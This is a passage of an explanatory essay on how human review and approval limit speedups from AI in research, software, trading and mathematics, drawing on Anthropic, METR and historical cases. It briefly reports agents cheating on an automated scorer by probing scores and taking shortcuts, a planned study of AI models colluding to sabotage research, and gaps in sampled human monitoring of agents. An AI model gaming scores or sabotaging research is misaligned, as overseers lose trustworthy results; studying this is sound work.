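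Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The copies chose their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

These figures don't give a speedup, because the researchers never reached 0.97 and nobody knows how long they would have needed. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the existing methods.

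People still did important work before and after the agents' five days. They chose a problem with a single measurable score, prepared the data and set up a server that scored each attempt automatically. They also gave each agent a different starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' score. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could learn quickly from their mistakes.

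People also had to check for cheating. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. Other agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks. Even so, they spent much less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with their own. They think designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck.

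The results transferred only partly to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on a new set of maths problems and 0.47 on programming problems. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. This was a weak test, because it covered only one method and used a simple way of scoring.

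A follow-up in August 2026 got better results on a production model. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix safety problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety tests. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's usual safety training, closed 72%. The April result is therefore no longer good evidence that such methods fail on production models.

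The follow-up also relied on tests that computers could score. In a related experiment with smaller models, Claude did better than 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose methods. Unlike Claude, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. Part of the search for cheating no longer needed people either, since Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39.

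AI can also choose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which people only entered an access key and opened a terminal. The agents wrote first drafts in 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, got comments from another AI and revised their papers. One run also waited 6.3 hours after reaching its usage limit, so access to computing power became a bottleneck once the human steps were removed. The runs show that AI can produce a paper without human steps, but they don't show that the paper answers a question people care about.

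### Faster code with a fixed goal

AI has improved quickly at tasks where a computer can check every attempt. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI. The faster program must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original program four times faster.

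In this test, a person sets the goal once, and the AI can then try, measure and revise without asking anyone. The numbers show how fast the program runs, not how much sooner a research project would finish.

### METR's exercise with imagined AI

Researchers can act out what working with AI that doesn't exist yet might be like. In March 2026, Kwa reported on a two-hour exercise in which three METR staff pretended to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The best models of February 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

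A manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities. Each turn stood for half a working day, and the players wrote down what they and their AI agents were doing in a shared spreadsheet. They played through two simulated days. The imagined AI succeeded at 80% of tasks that would take a person 40 hours and 50% of tasks that would take 200 hours, if the results were easy to verify. Kwa, who ran the game, decided how well the AI did on less clear-cut tasks. In the game, everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026.

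Most players estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as with the AI of February 2026, getting one to two weeks of work done in two days. Kwa notes that if a time horizon 17 times as long makes people three times as fast, speed is roughly proportional to the time horizon raised to the power 0.39. Each doubling of the horizon would then make people about 31% faster. If the speedup were five times, the players' upper estimate, each doubling would make them about 48% faster.

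The players spent most of their time telling agents what they wanted, trying to understand the results and checking them. By the second day, one player was fully occupied with what the other two players' agents had built. Agents could work through the night only if someone had prepared a long, well-defined task for them.

Kwa also sketched a future METR project, a study of whether AI models can work together to sabotage research. It would take about 42 days from start to finish, including about eight hours of work by AI agents. The critical path shows where the time goes:

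| Steps on the critical path | Days |
| --- | --- |
| METR researchers design the study, examine results and write the report | 6 |
| METR approves the plan and reviews the report internally | 10 |
| METR waits for access to an unreleased model and meanwhile fine-tunes public ones | 10 |
| Agents run the tests on those models | 2 |
| The company that made the unreleased model reviews the findings | 14 |
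| Total | 42 |

If the agents did their eight hours of work instantly, the project would finish less than 1% faster. If the company reviewed the findings at once, the project would take 28 days, a speedup of 1.5. Immediate access to the unreleased model would not help, because the fine-tuning takes ten days anyway. Without any human steps, the project would still take at least 12 days, so its speedup could not exceed 3.5.

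Kwa estimates that the agents would need three hours to build the tests, which would have taken over two weeks in 2024. That step is more than 100 times faster in calendar time. If it had taken exactly two weeks in 2024 and the other steps still took as long as they did then, the whole project would be only about 1.3 times faster.

The players' estimate of three to five times is compatible with the 42 days because they were judging how much they got done in two days, not how soon a project would finish. Working ahead on guesses might still save some of the waiting time.

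The exercise is weak evidence about the size of the speedup. Three people judged their own performance, the organiser partly decided when the AI succeeded or failed, and Kwa warns that the participants may have been too optimistic. The exercise also simulated only two days, which is too short to include a 14-day review.

It is more useful for identifying delays. METR's staff already know roughly how long it takes to get a colleague's approval or an AI company's comments, so these estimates don't depend on guesses about future AI. But the delays could change, and Kwa expects competition to push some organisations to streamline their reviews.

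### The same work with and without a human check

Comparing METR's trials with Anthropic's research project doesn't isolate the effect of human steps, because the tasks, the AI models and the measures all differ. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on tasks from real jobs, allows a closer comparison. OpenAI announced that AI could do these tasks about 100 times faster than experts, counting only the AI's own time. The paper also calculates how long the work takes if an expert reviews every result and redoes the unsatisfactory ones:

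time = AI's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

Here *w* is how often the AI's result is better than the expert's. Review takes 109 minutes on average. Lijo notes that including review and redoing lowers the speedup for GPT-5 to between 1.12 and 1.39. Even if GPT-5 never needed correcting, review alone would limit the speedup to 3.6.

That ceiling implies that an expert needs about six and a half hours for an average task. An AI whose results were good enough 90% of the time would then give a speedup of about 2.6. These figures are calculated from estimated times, not measured from people working this way. A current model should get closer to the ceiling than GPT-5 did.

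Skipping the review would remove the limit on speedup, but it can lower quality. In the Kyoto trial, drafts that no doctor had checked took the least time but were the worst. Time savings can also look larger when a study counts only the people who finish. The 20% saving in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomized experiment, covers only participants who completed the tasks.

Across these studies, AI brings the largest gains on closed tasks, where the goal is fixed and a computer can score the result. The gains are much smaller where people have to specify what they want, check the output or approve it. But closed tasks may also be easier for AI, so human steps may not explain the whole difference. A better test would give the same agents the same open-ended project twice, once with every human review and once with none, and have independent experts judge both results.

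## Records and self-reports from organisations that rely on AI

Experiments measure how fast people finish an assigned task. Organisations' records also cover choosing the tasks, passing work from one person to another and deciding what to do with the results. But companies rarely make staff work without AI for comparison, so it is harder to tell what would have happened without it. Anthropic is the best-documented case, but an unusual one, because its staff build the AI they use and the company sells it.

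### Three figures from Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Claude had written more than 80% of the code. In March, the company had asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. But in April, Anthropic wrote in that model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, that AI's effect was "well short of" a lasting doubling of the overall pace of the company's AI progress.

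All three statements can be true because they are about different things. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 hours on planning, meetings and reading results. With AI, the engineer produces eight times as much code in the same 20 hours and does the other work as before. Without AI, the same work would take 180 hours (160 for the code and 20 for the rest), which is 4.5 times as long. The same calculation gives 3.4 for the start of 2026, when code output was 5.8 times its old level.

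The engineer isn't 4.5 times as useful, though, because without AI nobody would have written most of that code. If code and other work have an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code with the same amount of planning is worth about 2.8 times as much. The pace of AI progress rises even less, because it also depends on computing power.

The survey did try to exclude extra work by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. Anthropic suspects many respondents didn't think carefully about such details, and expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

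Some of the extra code is clearly valuable even though it replaced no earlier work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, so without AI the errors would probably have remained.

As the amount of code grew, human review became a new bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Human attention limits review, but either attention or computing power could limit how many ideas are pursued, and Anthropic doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't give waiting times for review, so the size of the delay is unclear.

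### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold increase to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful output. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that they divide their time so as to get the most research done. If AI multiplies the code they write per hour by *g*, their total code output rises by

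*M* = *g* × (share of time spent coding now) / (share before AI) = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

Here *U* is the uplift, from the formula for two groups of tasks in the discussion of Baumol, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Anthropic has published *M* but not *g*. But for each value of σ, only one value of *g* makes *M* equal 8.

| σ | Code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
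| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Impossible | | |
| 0.3 | 114 times as much | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. With a low σ, researchers must have become enormously faster at coding, because they produce eight times as much code in much less time. Although the extra code is worth little, they have more time for everything else. With a high σ, they have become only moderately faster and spend most of their time coding, because code can replace much of their other work.

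These effects nearly cancel out only because the increase happens to be about eightfold. Near σ = 1, a change in σ changes the natural logarithm of the uplift by roughly

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)² / 2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

where β is the original share of time spent coding. The part in square brackets is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, the uplift would be 3.4 with σ at 0.5 and 6.0 with σ at 2, so Kwa's method would no longer give a clear answer.

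AI probably helps less with code in which mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa therefore also tries a model in which the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, AI must have made them about 23 times faster at low-stakes code and 2.8 times faster at high-stakes code, and their uplift would be 2.5. Across the splits that Kwa finds plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7.

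The first row of the table is the most relevant to the argument from human steps. With σ at 0, every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, as in Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, researchers could do only twice as much of the other work, and so use only twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, which seems to rule out a strict bottleneck.

That conclusion depends on coding having taken half of researchers' time. If it had taken 87.5%, code output could have risen eightfold even with σ at 0. It also depends on people writing only code they can use. One reader of Kwa's post pointed out that the limit of two holds only if researchers allocate their time optimally. Another comment describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

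Kwa's result is also evidence only about output, and doesn't say how soon any single study finishes.

Kwa gives three reasons why the true uplift could be below two:

- **Verbosity.** AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it used to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.
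- **Low-value code.** People use AI to write things they would never have written by hand. At METR, these include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.
- **Misallocated time.** Coding with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than their research needs.

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the increase. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code, and it has more than tripled since. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. The estimate could also be too low if AI sped up the rest of researchers' work. Making that work just 1.3 times faster would raise an uplift of 2.8 to 3.2.

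### Faster staff and computing power

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, gives reasons to doubt the survey's figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The essay distinguishes several things that a fourfold gain in productivity could mean:

- **Serial labour acceleration** is how many times faster the staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to do equally well without AI.
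- **Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times as many similar staff the company would need instead.
- **Current work acceleration** is how many times as long the past week's work would have taken without AI.

In the engineer example, current work acceleration is 4.5 and serial acceleration is about 2.8. A fourfold parallel acceleration is also worth less than a fourfold serial one. With the penalty for duplicated work that Davidson and Houlden assume, having four times as many researchers is worth about as much as having the same number work 2.3 times as fast.

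Greenblatt thinks a fourfold serial acceleration is very unlikely, and tentatively guesses 1.55 times for all staff and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Greenblatt was responding to the April system card, not the June code figures, which may explain part of the gap with Kwa. If the fourfold figure were correct, Greenblatt's median estimate for when AI can automate coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3.

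To get from faster staff to faster AI progress, Redwood Research uses a formula that includes computing power:

research progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs. Faster staff don't make training runs larger, so without additional computing power, the overall speedup is one-third plus two-thirds of the research speedup.

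| Serial labour acceleration | Speedup of research | Speedup of overall AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (the survey's median) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Even if the survey is right about serial acceleration, this formula puts overall progress below twice the old pace. Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would change the 1.8 to anything between 1.3 and 2.1. Anthropic said in April that doubling the pace would take an uplift of around 40, about ten times what it observed. Greenblatt is very sceptical and thinks about five would be enough.

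Computing power is the main limit on progress in this formula, so removing people from the process wouldn't remove that limit. But Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by the same formula makes research about 1.6 times faster even if nobody works any faster.

The April statement is now out of date. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic described a large gain in research speed from AI in its public risk report in August, though less than a doubling. In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible.

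METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 and that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times faster.

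METR compared the same company at two dates, and much besides AI changed between them. Using models from all developers, METR found an acceleration of only 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers.

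### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's economists studied how its staff spend their time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 employees' interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research departments.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast agents would shorten a session by at most a fifth, a speedup of 1.25. If people instead answered immediately, sessions could run up to five times as fast.

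The waiting does not necessarily hurt Anthropic much. An employee who keeps five agents going may be busy all day while each agent is idle for most of it. Making agents wait is sensible if their time is much cheaper than the employee's. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Finding out would require tracing which waits were on a project's critical path.

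Changes in employees' working days are better evidence that attention is scarce. The share of their Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown, but technical staff who manage nobody also spend 16% more. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

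Wilmers and colleagues also found that individual employees produced more after adopting new AI tools. Following each person over time removes the effect of permanent differences between people, but not of other things that changed at the same time, such as pressure to work faster. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an employee describing "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

The study compares 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters' code output rose by much more. The company later deleted or reversed code from agents no more often than code from people. But as *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* points out, the engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Those who started early may have had the work best suited to agents.

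Demand may be the limit for other departments. Each sales representative at Anthropic now closes more sales, but sales also depend on how many companies want Claude. If that number grew, sales per representative could have risen without any help from AI.

OpenAI's records show even faster growth, but in a less useful measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (pieces of text) in June 2026 as in November 2025. In legal roles, the increase was 13-fold. Agents produce tokens whether or not anybody reads them, so these figures measure how much people use AI, not how much more they achieve.

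### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its research and development is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measure uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

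According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then researched how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Both copies may misjudge Claude's contribution in the same way, but a constant bias would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

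The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster the whole process has become. If that work used to take 26% of the time and now took none, while everything else stayed the same, the whole process would be only 1.35 times faster. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller if supervising Claude takes a long time.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a more basic objection to counting tasks. In a 2025 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Narayanan asks people whether their own job could be split into well-defined tasks so that automating every task would automate the job. Narayanan suspects most would say no, but find the idea plausible for jobs they know less well. Like Jones, Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists is growing, though Narayanan knows of no task at which they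 beat AI.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. The talk dates from July, two months before Anthropic's figures, so it isn't a direct reply to them. Narayanan takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The staff study partly supports this. As agents took over coding, employees spent more time coordinating people and keeping track of agents, and a list of tasks from before AI might not include that work. But Narayanan's argument is mainly about whether jobs disappear. A process can get much faster while people still have jobs in it, and METR's estimate suggests that this has happened at Anthropic.

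The argument also depends on AI remaining worse than people at deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how each session had ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Five months later, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. AI can therefore already correct some bad decisions, but it seldom improved on good ones in that test.

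Anthropic keeps human review of its agents' activity from slowing them by having people check very little of it. IT之家 reports that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of this activity each week, and that people review only the 50 or so ranked highest in priority, about one in 2,000. This review causes almost no delay, but it would miss any serious problem that the automatic ranking placed too low.

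### Software teams outside AI companies

Anthropic's experience may not carry over to most software companies, which can't build their own AI or spend as much on computing power. The best evidence on other companies comes from Chen and Stratton (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* studied 300 million work events, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries, at 718 firms.

Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare how work changed at a firm that had just adopted a tool with how it changed over the same months at firms that had not. The effect of a busy season or a new programming language would cancel out if it were the same at all the firms, but the effect of a difference that led some firms to adopt early, such as plans for rapid growth, would not.

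Both simple coding assistants and AI agents made developers more productive at coding, but software output rose less than coding productivity did. For agents, Chen and Stratton attribute this gap to code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

Longer reviews and more rework can cancel the whole gain, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a change takes three days to write and one day to review, and reviewers accept every change. With AI, writing takes a day and a half, but review also takes a day and a half because the code is less familiar. If reviewers now send back a quarter of all changes, and each of those has to go through both steps again, an accepted change takes an average of three days divided by 0.75, or four days, the same as before. In the firms in the study, some of the gain did reach output.

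A shortage of human attention seems to be limiting output here, and the quality of the code makes the shortage worse. If AI agents wrote better code, reviewers could work faster without anybody replacing them. Weak demand for software could also make output rise slowly, but it wouldn't explain why reviews take longer or why reviewers send more code back.

Practitioners reported much the same before this study, but their reports are weaker evidence. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, collected eight sources from summer 2025, seven of them blog posts and similar material. One practitioner wrote that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing AI-generated code. Gəruslu presents the collection as illustrative and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

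Ordinary software work can also run short of computing capacity, a shortage that extra reviewers would not relieve. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year, and according to Anthropic it was struggling to add capacity fast enough.

Companies can also change who does which step. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This fits the idea that speeding up one step brings little benefit until the steps around it change. But all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the interviews can't show how similar companies fared that reorganised without AI or used AI without reorganising.

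### Security flaws that people have yet to fix

AI can speed up the search for security flaws, but other people still have to fix them. In a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic used the AI model Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software. The model found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the programme's first weeks. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defence had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

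Anthropic doesn't say how many of these flaws the software's maintainers have fixed or how long the fixes took, so its account doesn't show how large the backlog is.

The most likely limit is the maintainers' attention. They have to confirm that a flaw is real, fix it without breaking anything else, and release a new version. AI can draft the fix, but maintainers still have reason to check it because they are responsible for the software. With more computing power, Anthropic would mainly produce more reports for the same people to read.

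Low demand for fixes could also explain some of the backlog. Maintainers may reasonably leave a flaw alone if attackers are unlikely to reach it, or if they plan to replace the software soon. The number of flaws found doesn't show how many were left for these reasons and how many are dangerous but waiting for someone to have time to fix them.

It also doesn't show that maintainers have become slower. They may be fixing more flaws per month than ever while the backlog grows, because reports are arriving even faster. A fair test would compare how long the same maintainers take to fix equally serious flaws reported by people and by AI in the same months. If the times were similar, AI's reports would just be adding to an existing backlog. If AI's reports took longer, the next question would be whether they were harder to verify or maintainers trusted them less.

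## Cases in which humans were taken out of the loop

When people slow a process down, an organisation can try to run it without them. Telephone companies and stock exchanges did this long before modern AI, and mathematicians, software companies and armed forces have now partly done so. Much of what went wrong depended on which type of human step they removed.

### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone callers in the United States told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. The operator was there mostly to do the work, since callers rarely cared who made the connection. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could make the connection in 1889. But AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange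 in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigated why AT&T took so long to replace telephone operators with machines. AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, but the machines didn't match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. The rest of the business also depended on operators, who timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know a number. To do without them, AT&T needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods, and regulators had to approve new prices. In large cities, telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which callers couldn't dial until engineers matched letters to the digits.

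Feigenbaum and Gross capture this in a small model. The cost of an activity that depends on switching, such as billing, is

*g* = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β × *m*

Here γ₀ is 1 if the company has automated switching and 0 if not, and γᵢ is the same for the other activity. Automating both saves α. The company saves a further β if the two activities match (*m* = 1), either both manual or both automated. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when everything is manual, 0.90 when the company automates only switching, and 0.65 when it automates both. In the model, automating one step alone raises costs whenever β is more than half of α, as it is here. The company then gains only if it changes everything together, and it has to pay for every change.

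Automatic telephone switching paid off first in large cities, because manual switching got harder as a city grew. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have about a billion. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had at least partly automated switching in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, but in only 7% of those outside the top 500.

AT&T mainly gained throughput. One observer warned in 1930 that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators if it kept growing at the same rate. The time needed to set up a call across the continent also fell, from 23 minutes in 1915 to about 25 seconds half a century later, when callers could dial it themselves, though the network had far more lines by then.

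AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. In the smaller cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, the number fell by nearly half after the switch, less than expected, because companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They also hired more clerks and mechanics. Part of the human step moved to customers, who now had to dial. Some disliked dialling, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to do it. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that a decade later, women who had been operators when the machines arrived were more likely to have lower-paid jobs or no job.

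AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have affected its pace, but Britain and Australia also took 64 and 79 years, respectively, to go from their first automatic exchange to closing their last manual one. The delay is a weaker guide to how quickly AI could take over office work, because AT&T had to install machinery town by town, while a company can give a new AI model to all its offices on the same day. The company would still have to change whatever else depended on the people it replaced.

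### Trading at machine speed

Share trading used to rely on people shouting orders on exchange floors. By 2010 computers had taken over most of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) describes trading times that had shrunk from seconds to microseconds. It reports that on the New York Stock Exchange, the average time to complete small orders that could trade immediately fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009, a 14-fold speedup.

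A rule change helped bring this about. Before 2005, the SEC protected prices that exchanges quoted manually, so a fast market could not ignore a better price at a slow one. Nearly everyone who commented on the rule thought it was out of date. The new version let traders bypass any market that took more than a second to respond, according to the SEC Historical Society. The New York Stock Exchange automated its trading, but its share of the volume in the stocks it listed still fell from 79% to 25% in under five years. An exchange that kept people involved in every trade would probably have lost even more.

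The people on the floor had carried orders, but they could also notice when a price made no sense. The flash crash of May 6, 2010 showed what could happen without that judgement. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level. A program with such a rule sells eight times as fast when volume rises eightfold, even if much of that volume is computers trading with one another.

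The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied after the pause and recovered within about 23 minutes. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in other securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, after the market had turned.

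Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. As prices fell, they took the last contracts on offer at each price before slower traders could react. Kirilenko and colleagues propose more short pauses in trading, followed by an orderly reopening.

In June, the SEC (2010) approved a longer pause for individual shares. The rule stops trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% or more within five minutes. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said this would give buyers and sellers time to trade at rational prices. The rule puts human judgement back into the process, but only when a computer detects something unusual. One pause takes up 1.3% of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, so it slows trading very little. The rule does not protect against errors that move prices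 by less than 10%.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million because of a missing human check. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new trading software on seven of eight servers in late July 2012 but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the work. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and had later broken by moving part of the code.

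When the market opened on August 1, customer orders activated the old function. It could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending new ones. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, and it eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Knight still had some people in the loop. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as soon as the market opened. But the firm's main risk monitor gave no alerts, did not show the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and could not stop the trading. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While the orders kept going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

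Knight needed people to check the system before trading began. Nobody could have approved 4 million trades in 45 minutes, but a colleague could easily have compared the eight servers the day before without delaying a single order. If that check had cost $100 of a technician's time, even a one in 4.6 million chance of preventing such a loss would have justified it. The SEC thought that a simple double-check could have prevented the accident, and that Knight should also have had automatic limits and clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013).

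### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, the slow human step is refereeing, in which other mathematicians read a proof and judge whether it is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After about four years, the referees said they were 99% certain that it was right but could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could verify every step. Replacing the referees' judgement in this way took from 2003 to 2014, far longer than the refereeing.

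AI has changed proof checking mainly by rewriting proofs in Lean. A referee reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to get through the first version of the Riemann hypothesis proof from November 2026, and could not check it at that speed. Lean checks the proof instead, but people still have to make sure that the opening definitions and the final statement, a tiny part of the text, mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

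People did more of the work on another result from the same month, a faster method of finding the minimum-weight set of links that connects all the points in a network. The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Scott Aaronson explained in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and the three posted their paper on November 23, so unless they had early access, they went from the first idea to the finished paper in little more than a week. Human checking can therefore remain on the critical path without adding years to a project, at least when three experts give it their full attention.

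A wrong proof also does limited harm. Other mathematicians may waste time building on it, but they can discard it once someone finds the mistake. That makes mathematics an unusually favourable case for taking people out of the loop.

### AI that reviews code

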